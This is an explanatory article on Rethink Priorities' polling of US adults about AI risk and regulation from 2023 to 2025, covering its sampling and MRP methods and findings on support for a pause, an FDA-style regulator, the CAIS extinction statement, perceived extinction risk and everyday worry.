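# Rethink Priorities' polling of US public opinion on AI risk and regulation

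## Who runs these polls, and how do they estimate what US adults think?

Rethink Priorities is a US nonprofit research organisation that advises charities, donors and policymakers on where money and effort do the most good. Since April 2023 it has asked US adults whether companies should pause development of artificial intelligence (AI), whether government should regulate it, how likely it is to cause human extinction, and how much they worry about it day to day. The respondents are volunteers from online panels, which pollsters call an opt-in sample. These volunteers differ from the US adult population in age, education and other characteristics. Any figure Rethink Priorities publishes for "US adults" is therefore a population estimate from a statistical model, and it can differ from the share of respondents who gave that answer.

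Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. In a year-end post to donors, Davis (2025) says they did so because too few groups were doing comparative research rigorous enough to guide where resources should go. Many of its clients belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement of philanthropists, researchers and charities that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. In an appeal for donations, Rethink Priorities (2023) wrote of an organisation that is "intellectually independent and serves the EA community". Risk from advanced AI is one of that community's main causes, along with global poverty, farmed animals and pandemics, so Rethink Priorities has a stake in the subject of these polls.

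Rethink Priorities' Surveys and Data Analysis team runs the polls. David Moss, who studied philosophy at Cambridge and researches moral psychology, oversees the team. Two behavioural scientists, Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers, also worked on the polling. Elsey ran the analyses and drew the charts for the main AI polls, and Sleegers made the charts for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up that Moss wrote in August 2023. The public reports are a small part of the team's work. Most of it, according to Moss, is private commissions for effective altruist and "longtermist" organisations (those that prioritise the long-run future).

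Much of the team's earlier work was about the effective altruism movement. In December 2022 it was still called the "Survey and Movement Building Team", and Rethink Priorities' *RP Surveys+* (2022) drew its examples from the EA Survey, a survey of people in the movement. The team's work on other subjects included a 2019 survey on what leads people to vegetarian and vegan diets. In September 2022, Moss and Jamie E (2022) promised in *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA* to poll several thousand Americans each month on effective altruism and its causes. (Elsey posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jamie E.) The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed two months later, was to fund the project. When it resumed, Moss and Jamie E (2023) wrote with regret in *Re-announcing Pulse* that the delay had made them miss the recent rise in public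 interest in AI risk.

Two quick polls partly filled the gap, each after a public appeal about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The polling company YouGov soon asked Americans about the letter, telling some of them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) set out to repeat and extend YouGov's poll, also drawing on polls by Monmouth University and Harris-MITRE, to see whether the answers held up under different wording. They hoped the results would inform policy and advocacy.

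The second appeal was a one-sentence statement released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent figures in AI industry and research signed it, along with other public figures. The statement proposes no policy, and Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, warn that people who agree with it may still reject specific measures. Their June poll included three other questions on AI, but the team kept those results for private analysis.

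| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | AI topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| April poll | 14 April 2023 | 2,444 | Pause, regulation, extinction, worry |
| June poll | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 | CAIS statement, extinction, worry |
| Follow-up | Published August 2023 | 1,101, of whom 342 disagreed with the CAIS statement | Reasons for disagreeing |
| Pulse, first wave | July–September 2024 | 4,890 | Worry, stances on AI |
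| Pulse, second wave | February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | Worry, stances on AI |

One date in Rethink Priorities' April report is uncertain. The forum version has 14 April in the summary and 21 April in the method section, but the PDF has 14 April throughout.

### From volunteers to a population estimate

Respondents in 2023 came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer researchers' questions for pay. Its US members aged 18 and over saw an offer titled "A survey about current attitudes". The title didn't mention AI, so people with a special interest in the subject had no reason to seek the survey out. The April survey took about five minutes and paid £0.75 (roughly $0.93), and the June survey took about four minutes and paid £0.60. The team set no quotas, so it didn't reserve places for groups such as older people or people without a degree.

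The team placed two attention checks among the demographic questions, one near the start and one near the end. They excluded anyone who failed either check, withheld consent, or did not finish the survey. This reduced the April sample from 2,523 to 2,444 and the June sample from 2,503 to 2,407, losses of 3 to 4%.

The remaining respondents were a convenient crowd and nobody's idea of a cross-section. To get from them to US adults, the team used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The second half of the name is the easier half, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about some policy. Of these, 700 are under 45, and 45% of them (315 people) support it. The other 300 are older, and 60% of them (180 people) support it. The raw figure is 495 out of 1,000, or 49.5%. Now suppose that in the population only 45% of adults are under 45 and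 55% are older. With each group at its true size, the estimate becomes

0.45 × 45% + 0.55 × 60% = 20.25% + 33% = 53.25%.

Weighting has turned minority support into majority support without changing anyone's answer. Poststratification does the same calculation with many more groups. It multiplies the rate of support in each group by the group's share of the adult population, then adds the results.

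Correcting for age alone would work poorly, since an older person on Prolific may well have more schooling than most people that age. So Elsey and Moss divided the population by state, region, age, education, household income, sex, race and party. This creates too many groups to estimate opinion in each by averaging its respondents' answers. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, six age brackets and five levels of education already make 3,060 combinations, more than the number of respondents in either poll, before counting income, race or party. Most combinations would have no respondents, and many others would have only one, whose answer would have to represent thousands of people.

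Regression gets round this by using all the respondents to estimate how each trait shifts the answer, then predicting the answer for every combination of traits, including those with no respondents. The multilevel part determines how much weight a group's own answers get when it has few respondents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only four people answer from a small state and three of them favour a policy. Raw support there is 75%. If similar people elsewhere support the policy at a rate of 50%, the model might give the four answers a weight of one tenth and the wider pattern nine tenths, for an estimate of 52.5%. If 400 people from the state had answered, again with 75% in favour, the weights would roughly reverse and the estimate would be about 73%. In practice, the model estimates the weights from how much states vary in the data.

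Elsey and Moss also included each state's Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote in the model, so the estimate for a state with few respondents is pulled towards those for states that voted similarly. The model also lets the effect of education differ by age and the effect of sex differ by race. Because the model borrows information across groups, a small group with unusual opinions will look more ordinary in the estimates than it is.

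The team took the size of each combination of traits from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. Because the bureau does not ask about party, the team fitted another multilevel regression, this time to Harvard University's 2020 Cooperative Election Study, and used it to estimate how each combination divides by party.

Elsey and Moss support the method by citing a 2015 paper by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. The precedent is respectable but does not fully apply to polls about AI. Election forecasters can check their estimates against the official vote count, but there will never be a count of the nation's opinions of AI. The model also uses party and past voting, which predict a person's vote very well but their views on AI much less well. The April poll, for example, found no shift in support for a pause by political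 identity. On such a question, having too many Democrats in the sample introduces little error, so correcting for party does little to improve the estimate.

Because the model is Bayesian, it produces a probability distribution for the population share on each question. The reports give the average of that distribution and its 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability. In June, for example, the estimated share of adults who would put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero was 13%, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%. The team rounds the average to a whole number but keeps one decimal place in the interval, since rounding both ends could make it look narrower than it is.

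Even for a random sample, the margin of error varies between estimates, though news reports usually give one figure for the whole poll. The textbook margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For 2,444 people, it is 2 percentage points when opinion splits evenly and 0.9 points for an answer that only 5% choose. For a subgroup of 100 people who split evenly, it is almost 10 points. In MRP, the margin also depends on how much information the model can use from similar people, so each estimate needs its own interval.

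### People the panel does not reach

An online poll can't reach people who don't use the internet, who make up around 7% of US adults according to a 2021 Pew Research Center figure cited by Elsey and Moss. To see whether a sample of unusually heavy internet users had skewed the results, Elsey and Moss asked respondents how often they used the internet. They couldn't include the answers in MRP, which requires knowing how many adults have each full combination of traits. Ordinary weighting can use overall totals for each trait, so they computed a second set of estimates with weights that included internet use, and found little if any difference from the first. Jamie E and Moss got the same result in June.

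The April report also compares frequent with infrequent internet users, holding demographic traits constant. The two groups differed on some questions, and where they did, the infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI. So if the sample has too many frequent internet users, it probably understates concern.

Online surveys miss the 7% of US adults who are never online, but that group's small size limits how much this can skew the results. If half of the other 93% support a proposal, national support could range from 46.5%, if no offline adults support it, to 53.5%, if they all do. A more plausible 20-point gap between the two groups would shift the national figure by 1.4 points.

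A more serious problem is that people who are online but would never join Prolific may differ from its members, even within the same demographic group. MRP uses the answers of a 60-year-old woman who takes paid surveys to estimate the views of women of the same age, state, race, education, income and party who don't. She may use chatbots more than they do, like new technology more, or have more patience with abstract questions. Suppose that in every demographic group, half the panel's members favour a policy but only 40% of everyone else does. The estimate will be 50% whatever weights the analyst applies, and a sample ten times as large will only narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate. The survey's neutral title helps with the smaller problem of members choosing surveys by topic, but it doesn't affect who joins the panel.

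For this reason, the printed intervals understate the real uncertainty. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the report on the first wave, says that the full uncertainty is greater than the statistical margins. How much greater cannot be calculated from the sample. A probability-based panel addresses the problem at recruitment. For a poll in October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) used one run by the polling company Ipsos, which recruits from a sample of postal addresses and so does not depend on people who go looking for surveys, although those it invites can still refuse.

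Weighting also doesn't correct for pseudo-opinions, which are answers from people who had no view on a matter until they were surveyed. Elsey and Moss raised this concern about their own April questions, which covered a subject they thought was new to most respondents, and called the results preliminary.

### What changed with Pulse

The Pulse surveys use the same core statistical method as in 2023. The first wave uses the same traits in its regression and reports the same kind of interval, but takes its population counts from newer census data (the 2022 five-year American Community Survey). In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) again adjust for age, sex, income, race, education, state, region and party.

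Recruitment changed considerably in 2024. Rethink Priorities drew respondents from panels assembled by the company CloudResearch and added quotas based on census figures for age, sex, race, income, region and education, and on Gallup polling for party. Quotas help make the sample resemble the population from the start, so the model has less to correct.

The survey also lost 39% of the people who began it, compared with 3 to 4% in 2023. Of the 8,034 who started, 5,627 remained after the first attention checks and early exits. Software that looks for bots, duplicates and fraud reduced the number to 5,207. The last stage removed people who repeatedly failed to tick items that nearly everyone ticks, or who repeatedly claimed to recognise things the researchers had made up, leaving 4,890. Part of the difference from 2023 may arise because Prolific vets its members before any survey begins.

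These changes mostly improve the individual surveys, but they complicate comparisons over time. The April and June polls of 2023 drew on the same pool by the same method, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the sampling. The panel changed between June 2023 and the summer of 2024. If CloudResearch's respondents are more anxious about AI than Prolific's, even among people of the same age, education and party, their answers will look like a rise in public worry, and MRP cannot distinguish this from a real rise.

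## Do Americans support a pause, regulation and the extinction-risk statement?

Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls found that Americans supported a pause in AI development, a federal regulator and the CAIS statement on extinction risk, each by at least two to one. Other pollsters also found more support than opposition that year, but the margin varied a lot depending on who asked and how. Estimates of support for a pause ranged from 51% to 69% in polls only eleven days apart.

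### A pause on AI development

In the April poll, Elsey and Moss asked about the Pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute had published the previous month. They said that "some" technology leaders had signed it, summarised the opposing view of "other technology leaders", and asked whether respondents would support or oppose a pause on certain kinds of AI research. They estimate that 51% of Americans would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% are neutral and 4% don't know.

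On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It gave them no opposing argument, and 69% expressed support. To test whether the one-sided wording had produced that result, YouGov ran an experiment from 7 to 11 April, randomly assigning 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question.

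| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter's case only | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter's case only | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter's case and its critics' | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders for, "other" leaders against | 51% | 25% | 24% |

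Elsey and Moss suggest that they may have found less support than YouGov because their framing was more neutral. They cite slightly different figures for YouGov's experiment (58–61% support and 19–23% opposition). The balanced version of YouGov's question provides some evidence against their explanation. Respondents read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has large social and economic benefits, yet 60% supported a pause, 9 points more than in the Rethink Priorities poll.

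The polls also offered different answers. The five answer shares in YouGov's first poll leave no room for a neutral option, and its account of the experiment calls uncommitted respondents "unsure". Elsey and Moss offered both "neutral" and "don't know". A neutral option can attract people who lean mildly towards a pause, which would lower support. But it should also attract mild opponents, and opposition was higher in the Rethink Priorities poll than in any of YouGov's. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in that poll, compared with 75% in YouGov's balanced version. So the neutral option explains little of the gap in support, unless it attracted far more supporters than opponents.

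The polls also differed in several other ways. "Some" leaders is a weaker endorsement than "more than 1,000", and "other technology leaders" may be a more persuasive source of objections than unnamed critics. The respondents came from different panels, and YouGov's respondents had just answered questions about what might end the human race. YouGov's original question got 69% support on 3 April but 61% about a week later with the same wording, after the company had changed the preceding questions and limited the sample to citizens. That drop is almost as large as the gap that Elsey and Moss attribute to framing.

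YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each version went to about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between any two versions is more than 7 points. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The evidence for the direction of opinion is stronger. In a September press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), Rethink Priorities wrote that support exceeds opposition "across different framings and surveys", and other polls agree. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes YouGov polls in which 56% supported a six-month pause and 20% opposed it in June 2023, compared with 58% and 19% in August. Fewer people supported a ban. When the polling company Public First asked about banning new AI research in March 2023, 24% of respondents thought it a good idea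 and 48% a bad one.

### A regulator like the FDA

Elsey and Moss also asked the April respondents whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimate that 70% of adults would answer yes, 21% no and 9% "don't know". When Monmouth University (2023) made the same comparison with the FDA in a January telephone poll of 805 adults, 55% favoured such an agency and 41% opposed it.

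The two polls differ by 15 points in support, and one found nearly twice as much opposition as the other. Monmouth asked whether people favoured or opposed having such an agency, while Elsey and Moss asked whether AI *should* be regulated by one, yes or no. Someone who wants rules of some kind could say yes to the second question without thinking much about the agency. The polls were also about eleven weeks apart, and both GPT-4 and the Pause letter came out in between.

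Other polls found support between the two. VPA (2023), a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, asked in September without mentioning the FDA and found 62% for a federal agency and 38% against. According to AI Impacts, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found likely voters in favour by 62% to 27% in both March and September, so there is little sign of a trend over those months. The vaguest proposal had the most support, with 82% in favour of government regulation of AI in a November 2022 Harris-MITRE poll that Elsey and Moss cite.

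Women were more likely than men to support both a regulator and a pause, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that warnings about AI might put people off because "nerdy white men" deliver most of them, Moss replied in the comments on Rethink Priorities' follow-up study that this was hard to square with women's greater support for both measures. The oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause. But women and older adults were also the most sceptical that AI will ever become more intelligent than people, so their support for a pause probably doesn't come from a belief that it will.

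Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans or independents did, but support for a pause hardly varied by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, with no government involved, or that some may have disliked the FDA model in particular. Later evidence fits the first explanation better. VPA did not mention the FDA, and 76% of Democrats still supported an agency, compared with 54% of Republicans. The gap was wider in Monmouth's poll, which did make the FDA comparison. Its release, as reprinted by NJB Magazine, gives 70% support among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. Mentioning a federal agency seems to be enough to divide the parties, though the FDA comparison may widen the gap.

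Elsey and Moss used a regression to examine which attitudes were associated with support for a pause, holding demographic traits and the other AI attitudes constant. People who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more inclined to support a pause. Those who expected clearly more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. People who expected more good were also more likely to oppose regulation, but worry and the perceived likelihood of extinction were not robustly associated with views on regulation. These associations come from a single point in time, and a general dislike of AI could explain all of them.

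### The extinction-risk statement

In June, each respondent rated both how far they agreed with the CAIS statement and how far they supported it. Jamie E and Moss varied which scale came first and which end of the scale was at the top, so that neither order would bias the totals. They estimate that 59% of adults agree with the statement, 26% disagree and 12% are neutral, while 58% support it, 22% oppose it and 18% are neutral. Asking about support instead of agreement barely changed the positive share but moved some respondents from negative to neutral. This may be because a person can think it wrong to rank AI with nuclear war and still not object to anyone working on the problem.

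YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) asked 2,000 adult citizens about the same statement in the same week. AI Impacts reports that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. Jamie E and Moss found a similar level of agreement but 8 points more disagreement, and the wording of the statement cannot explain that difference. Rethink Priorities had also found more opposition to a pause than YouGov did. Some of that gap, too, may have come from the panel or the answer options rather than from a more neutral question.

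Agreement was 15 points higher in July than in June. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution about AI, reported in *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches* that 70% of voters agreed, and AI Impacts lists disagreement at 11%. YouGov conducted both polls, so a change of polling company cannot explain the rise. The July poll sampled only voters, and many of its other questions were about dangers from AI. Either could have raised agreement.

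A lasting shift in opinion is less likely. In October the polling company Deltapoll asked adults in nine countries, including 1,126 in the United States, about nearly the same statement. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, so the US figure was no higher than 56%. Disagreement did not exceed 13% in any country. Compared with these polls, Rethink Priorities' 59% agreement looks ordinary, but its 26% disagreement is unusually high.

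In the June poll, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement or oppose it, although a majority of them still backed it. Disbelief in extinction does not explain this well, because in April younger adults had been more likely than older ones to give it some chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses for comparison a later survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40% agreed. That result is consistent with lower support among young adults, but one university is weak evidence about a generation.

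### Why some people disagreed

To find out why people disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities put it to 1,101 new Prolific members and asked them to explain their answers briefly in writing. Lance Bush, a researcher, sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and Moss reviewed the results and coded the comments again. A comment could count towards several themes, but only if the respondent expressed them explicitly. For instance, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

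| Theme | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many of the people who named other priorities objected to the statement placing AI alongside risks such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Moss points out that someone who ranks AI lower might still support action on it. Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Forum readers argued over whether adding it would have gained support on the left or lost support on the right, and Moss answered that nobody really knew the direction of the effect, let alone its size.

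Moss writes that the "not yet" comments may surprise readers concerned about AI safety. Many respondents thought it obvious that a danger AI does not yet pose needs no attention now. One recalled writing a school paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity. The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that AI will not become dangerous soon, or that there will be time to react if it does. Respondents may have had these in mind, but few wrote them down. Those who trusted in human control mostly reasoned that AI can do only what people program it to do.

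The 23.4% is a share of those who disagreed with the statement, as Moss explained in the comments on Rethink Priorities' study. It amounts to about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. The figure is easy to misread, and one forum reader took it to mean that only 23% of the public doubted AI could cause extinction. It also excludes doubters who gave a different reason for disagreeing, and any who agreed with the statement anyway.

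Age made the clearest difference. Among respondents who disagreed, 43.3% of those younger than the median age of 30 mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones (p = 0.0027). Moss calls the analysis exploratory, but this difference would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 18 comparisons. Older respondents more often denied that AI would cause extinction (28.4% vs. 19.1%), but that difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.048).

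The age pattern also affects the ranking of themes, because the team did not weight these answers to match the population. If only a fifth of the adults who disagree nationally are under 30, the same rates would give about 31% for other priorities and 27% for denying extinction, a far narrower lead than in the sample. Moss also warns that some of the reasons people gave could be rationalisations after the fact, so answering an objection might leave the person just as opposed.

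### How much the answers mean

One of Elsey and Moss's own results supports their warning about pseudo-opinions. They estimate that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Less than three months earlier, Monmouth had asked a similar question and found 9% and 41%. Monmouth described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suspect made people think of hostile machines. Elsey and Moss also offered more gradations of good and harm. If differences like these could shift the balance so far, many people cannot have had a settled view.

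Answers about policy were more consistent. More respondents supported a pause than opposed it under every wording, and support was higher among those who expected more harm or were more worried, as it should be if people understood the question. Respondents also distinguished a pause from a ban. However, people could give these answers without having thought much about AI. A general feeling that new technology should slow down would produce the same pattern, and that feeling could weaken once people heard about the drawbacks of a pause.

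People's views on the CAIS statement do not translate directly into views on policy. Jamie E and Moss note that the mismatch can run both ways, because people who reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may still want concrete safeguards. One respondent in the follow-up study denied any risk of extinction but wanted AI "carefully used and monitored". The mismatch ran the other way in the July poll for the AI Policy Institute, where 70% of the voters surveyed agreed with the statement but, by AI Impacts' figures, only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research.

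## How likely do Americans think AI extinction is, and how much do they worry?

A person can support the CAIS statement without thinking extinction is likely. Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood directly in both of its 2023 polls. Elsey and Moss estimate that in April, 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". But 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to eventually become more intelligent than people.

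A few days earlier, YouGov had found that 44% of adult citizens thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. YouGov's question had no deadline, so Elsey and Moss suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. Other answers in the same poll support this, as only 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade from any cause, compared with 51% within a millennium. An estimate of 9% for AI alone within 10 years looks reasonable next to that 18%. The polls also used different labels, and "somewhat likely" is probably easier to choose than "moderately likely".

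Naming a particular danger also seems to raise concern. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Logically, anyone concerned about either cause should also be concerned about the end of the human race in general.

The polls differ on which age groups are most concerned. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and older. Monmouth University found the reverse in January, with 61% of people aged 55 and over worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, compared with 46% of those under 35. Rethink Priorities' April results look more like YouGov's. Both of those polls used online panels, while Monmouth telephoned a random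 sample. Older people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, a difference MRP would not correct for.

Elsey and Moss also asked respondents to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change (27%), an asteroid impact (9%), a pandemic (8%) and AI (4%). Elsey pointed out in the comments on the forum version of the report that this format doesn't record second choices. AI could get almost no votes even if many people ranked it just behind nuclear war. YouGov avoided this problem by asking about nine causes separately, and AI came seventh for likelihood and fifth for concern.

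### Whether people hid their views

Some respondents may have hidden their real views because they feared seeming irrational if they said AI could wipe out humanity, or naive if they said it couldn't. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of the US population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, since people who hide their own opinion have little reason to misreport their guess about what others think.

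Most adults (64%) guessed between 0 and 20%, and the most common choice was the lowest bracket, 0 to 10%. That roughly matches the 9% who held the view themselves. Elsey and Moss fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 100%, to get more exact figures from the brackets. This gave an average guess of 18% and a median of 13%.

Both figures are above 9%, which might mean that some people understated their own fears. It could also mean that people overestimated how alarmed others were, perhaps because the Pause letter had been in the news. If 13% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely but only 9% said so when asked directly, a well-informed guess would be 13%. The results would be identical if only 9% held the view and all of them admitted it, but people guessed too high. Careless guessing would also raise the average, since a guess can miss 9%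 by far more on the high side than on the low side.

Elsey and Moss acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They propose testing whether people who generally give socially approved answers also show a larger gap between their own views and their guesses about others' views.

### Three summaries of one set of answers

In June, Jamie E and Moss asked respondents to give the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as a percentage instead of a verbal rating. They estimate that the most common answer was around 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%. Using a separate model, they estimate that 13% answered exactly zero.

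These numbers can all describe the same population. Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80. The most common answer is 1, the median is 15 (halfway between the two middle answers, 10 and 20), and the mean is 25.8. The three highest answers contribute 190 of the total of 258. If the person who answered 80 had said 100, the mean would rise to 27.8 while the median and the most common answer stayed the same.

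The mean estimate of a 26% chance of extinction therefore gives a poor idea of the typical American's answer. Jamie E and Moss warn that the mean may mislead and recommend showing the whole distribution. For comparison, they cite estimates collected by the blogger Scott Alexander, including 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher Will MacAskill and more than 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will kill everyone. The median in a survey of AI researchers was around 5 to 10%, a little below the public's.

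The answer format makes a large difference. Jamie E and Moss note that 66% of adults chose "not at all likely" in April, apparently on the 10-year question, but only 13% gave a zero in June. The later deadline explains some of this, but a person who puts the chance at 1% could also reasonably call it "not at all likely". Jamie E and Moss doubt that respondents fully understood what their percentages implied. Some may have typed 50 because they had no idea. The June results are good evidence that opinions varied widely, but much weaker evidence of how much risk people perceived.

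### Good and harm

Aside from the risk of extinction, adults in the April poll were fairly optimistic about AI. 48% expected more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, 19% expected an even balance, and 2% had no opinion. Men were more optimistic than women. Respondents to Monmouth's January poll were far more pessimistic, with 9% expecting more good, 41% expecting more harm, and 46% expecting about equal amounts.

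Monmouth offered just those three answers, so people who leaned slightly towards good may have chosen "about equal". But the finer gradations in the April poll cannot explain the whole difference. Elsey and Moss found 27 points fewer in the middle than Monmouth did. If all of those people had moved to the optimistic side, Monmouth's optimistic share would have reached 36%, well short of the 48% in the April poll, and its pessimistic share would have stayed at 41%.

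It's unlikely that public opinion changed suddenly, either. Monmouth had asked the same question in 2015 and found 11% expecting more good and 42% more harm, almost the same as eight years later. The wording of Monmouth's question probably mattered more. It mentioned computers that think for themselves and asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" them, which presents AI as a future invention rather than software people already use. The difference between a random telephone sample and paid online volunteers may also have contributed. Given these differences, the 48% is weak evidence that the public was optimistic about AI in 2023.

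### Worry from 2023 to 2025

When YouGov asks how "concerned" people are about extinction, the answers could reflect how likely they think it is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. Elsey and Moss wanted to measure only anxiety, so they asked how much people worry, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on their own lives and on society. All four surveys included this question.

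| Survey | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27% | 45% | 21% | 7% |
| June 2023 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| Pulse, 2024 | 19% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| Pulse, 2025 | 19% | 37% | 29% | 15% |

Some of these shares are calculated by subtraction, and rounding affects the totals. Rethink Priorities later reported 44% for "only a little bit" in April 2023, but 45% fits the original report's total of 72% for the two lowest answers.

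Most adults worried little about AI in every survey, including the one in June 2023, when half of them put the chance of extinction at 15% or more. Something Elsey and Moss had found in April may help explain this. Worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction, and was least associated with believing that AI would surpass human intelligence. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find job losses easier to imagine than extinction, and may think about them more because they feel able to prepare for them. However, the question about good and harm may capture every kind of concern at once.

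To compare surveys, the team uses the Probability of Superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from one group is higher than one from another group, with ties counted as half:

(pairs where A is higher + 0.5 × pairs where A and B are equal) ÷ all pairs

A result of 0.5, or 50%, means that neither group tends to give higher answers. The rounded shares in the table are enough to compare 2025 with April 2023. The chance that the 2025 answer is higher is

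0.37 × 0.27 + 0.29 × (0.27 + 0.45) + 0.15 × (0.27 + 0.45 + 0.21) ≈ 0.448.

The chance of a tie is

0.19 × 0.27 + 0.37 × 0.45 + 0.29 × 0.21 + 0.15 × 0.07 ≈ 0.289.

Adding half the ties to the first figure gives 0.448 + 0.145 ≈ 0.59. Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, report the same value, and 0.57 for the comparison with June 2023. They take these values to mean that 57 to 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023.

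That explanation is wrong. The calculation pairs random people from 2023 with random people from 2025, rather than comparing each person's own answers, and it includes half the ties. Suppose 8% of adults went from "not at all" to "a fair amount", another 8% went from "only a little bit" to "a lot", and everyone else gave the same answer. This would produce exactly the change in shares between April 2023 and 2025, and a Probability of Superiority of 0.59, although only 16% of adults had become more worried.

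Most of the rise came between June 2023 and the 2024 wave. The value was 56% for that interval, compared with 52% between April and June 2023 and 51% between the two Pulse waves. The larger rise coincided with Rethink Priorities' move from Prolific to CloudResearch, so a more anxious panel could account for some or all of it. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *Pulse 2024*, suggest instead that wider use of tools such as ChatGPT, and media coverage of their possible downsides, made people more worried. When a reader asked about the cause, Moss said the surveys had not examined it. He added that people who agreed with the CAIS statement had mentioned warnings from technology experts, the *Terminator* films and the speed at which AI seemed to be learning.

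In 2025 women, Democrats and people on lower incomes worried more than others. Jamie E and Moss thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to test this in a third wave of Pulse later that year. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published any results from one.

Moss and Jamie E had hoped that monthly surveys would show how opinion reacted to media coverage. When they revived Pulse in 2023, they had funding for only one year and switched to a quarterly schedule to save money. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for the first wave, and the second began about seven months later. With so few surveys, the team cannot link a change in worry to a particular event, such as the release of a new model.

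### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI and those who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, have sometimes dismissed each other's concerns. Pulse tested whether the public is divided in the same way. In 2025, about half the sample (2,818 people) rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement).

| Stance | What the statement proposed | Mean, 2025 |
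|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations are a concern | 1.4 |
| Danger | AI could pose a significant danger to humanity, which calls for research, regulation or even a pause | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Bias and privacy should get more attention than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Acceleration | AI should advance as fast as possible for its benefits, without a focus on risks | −0.3 |

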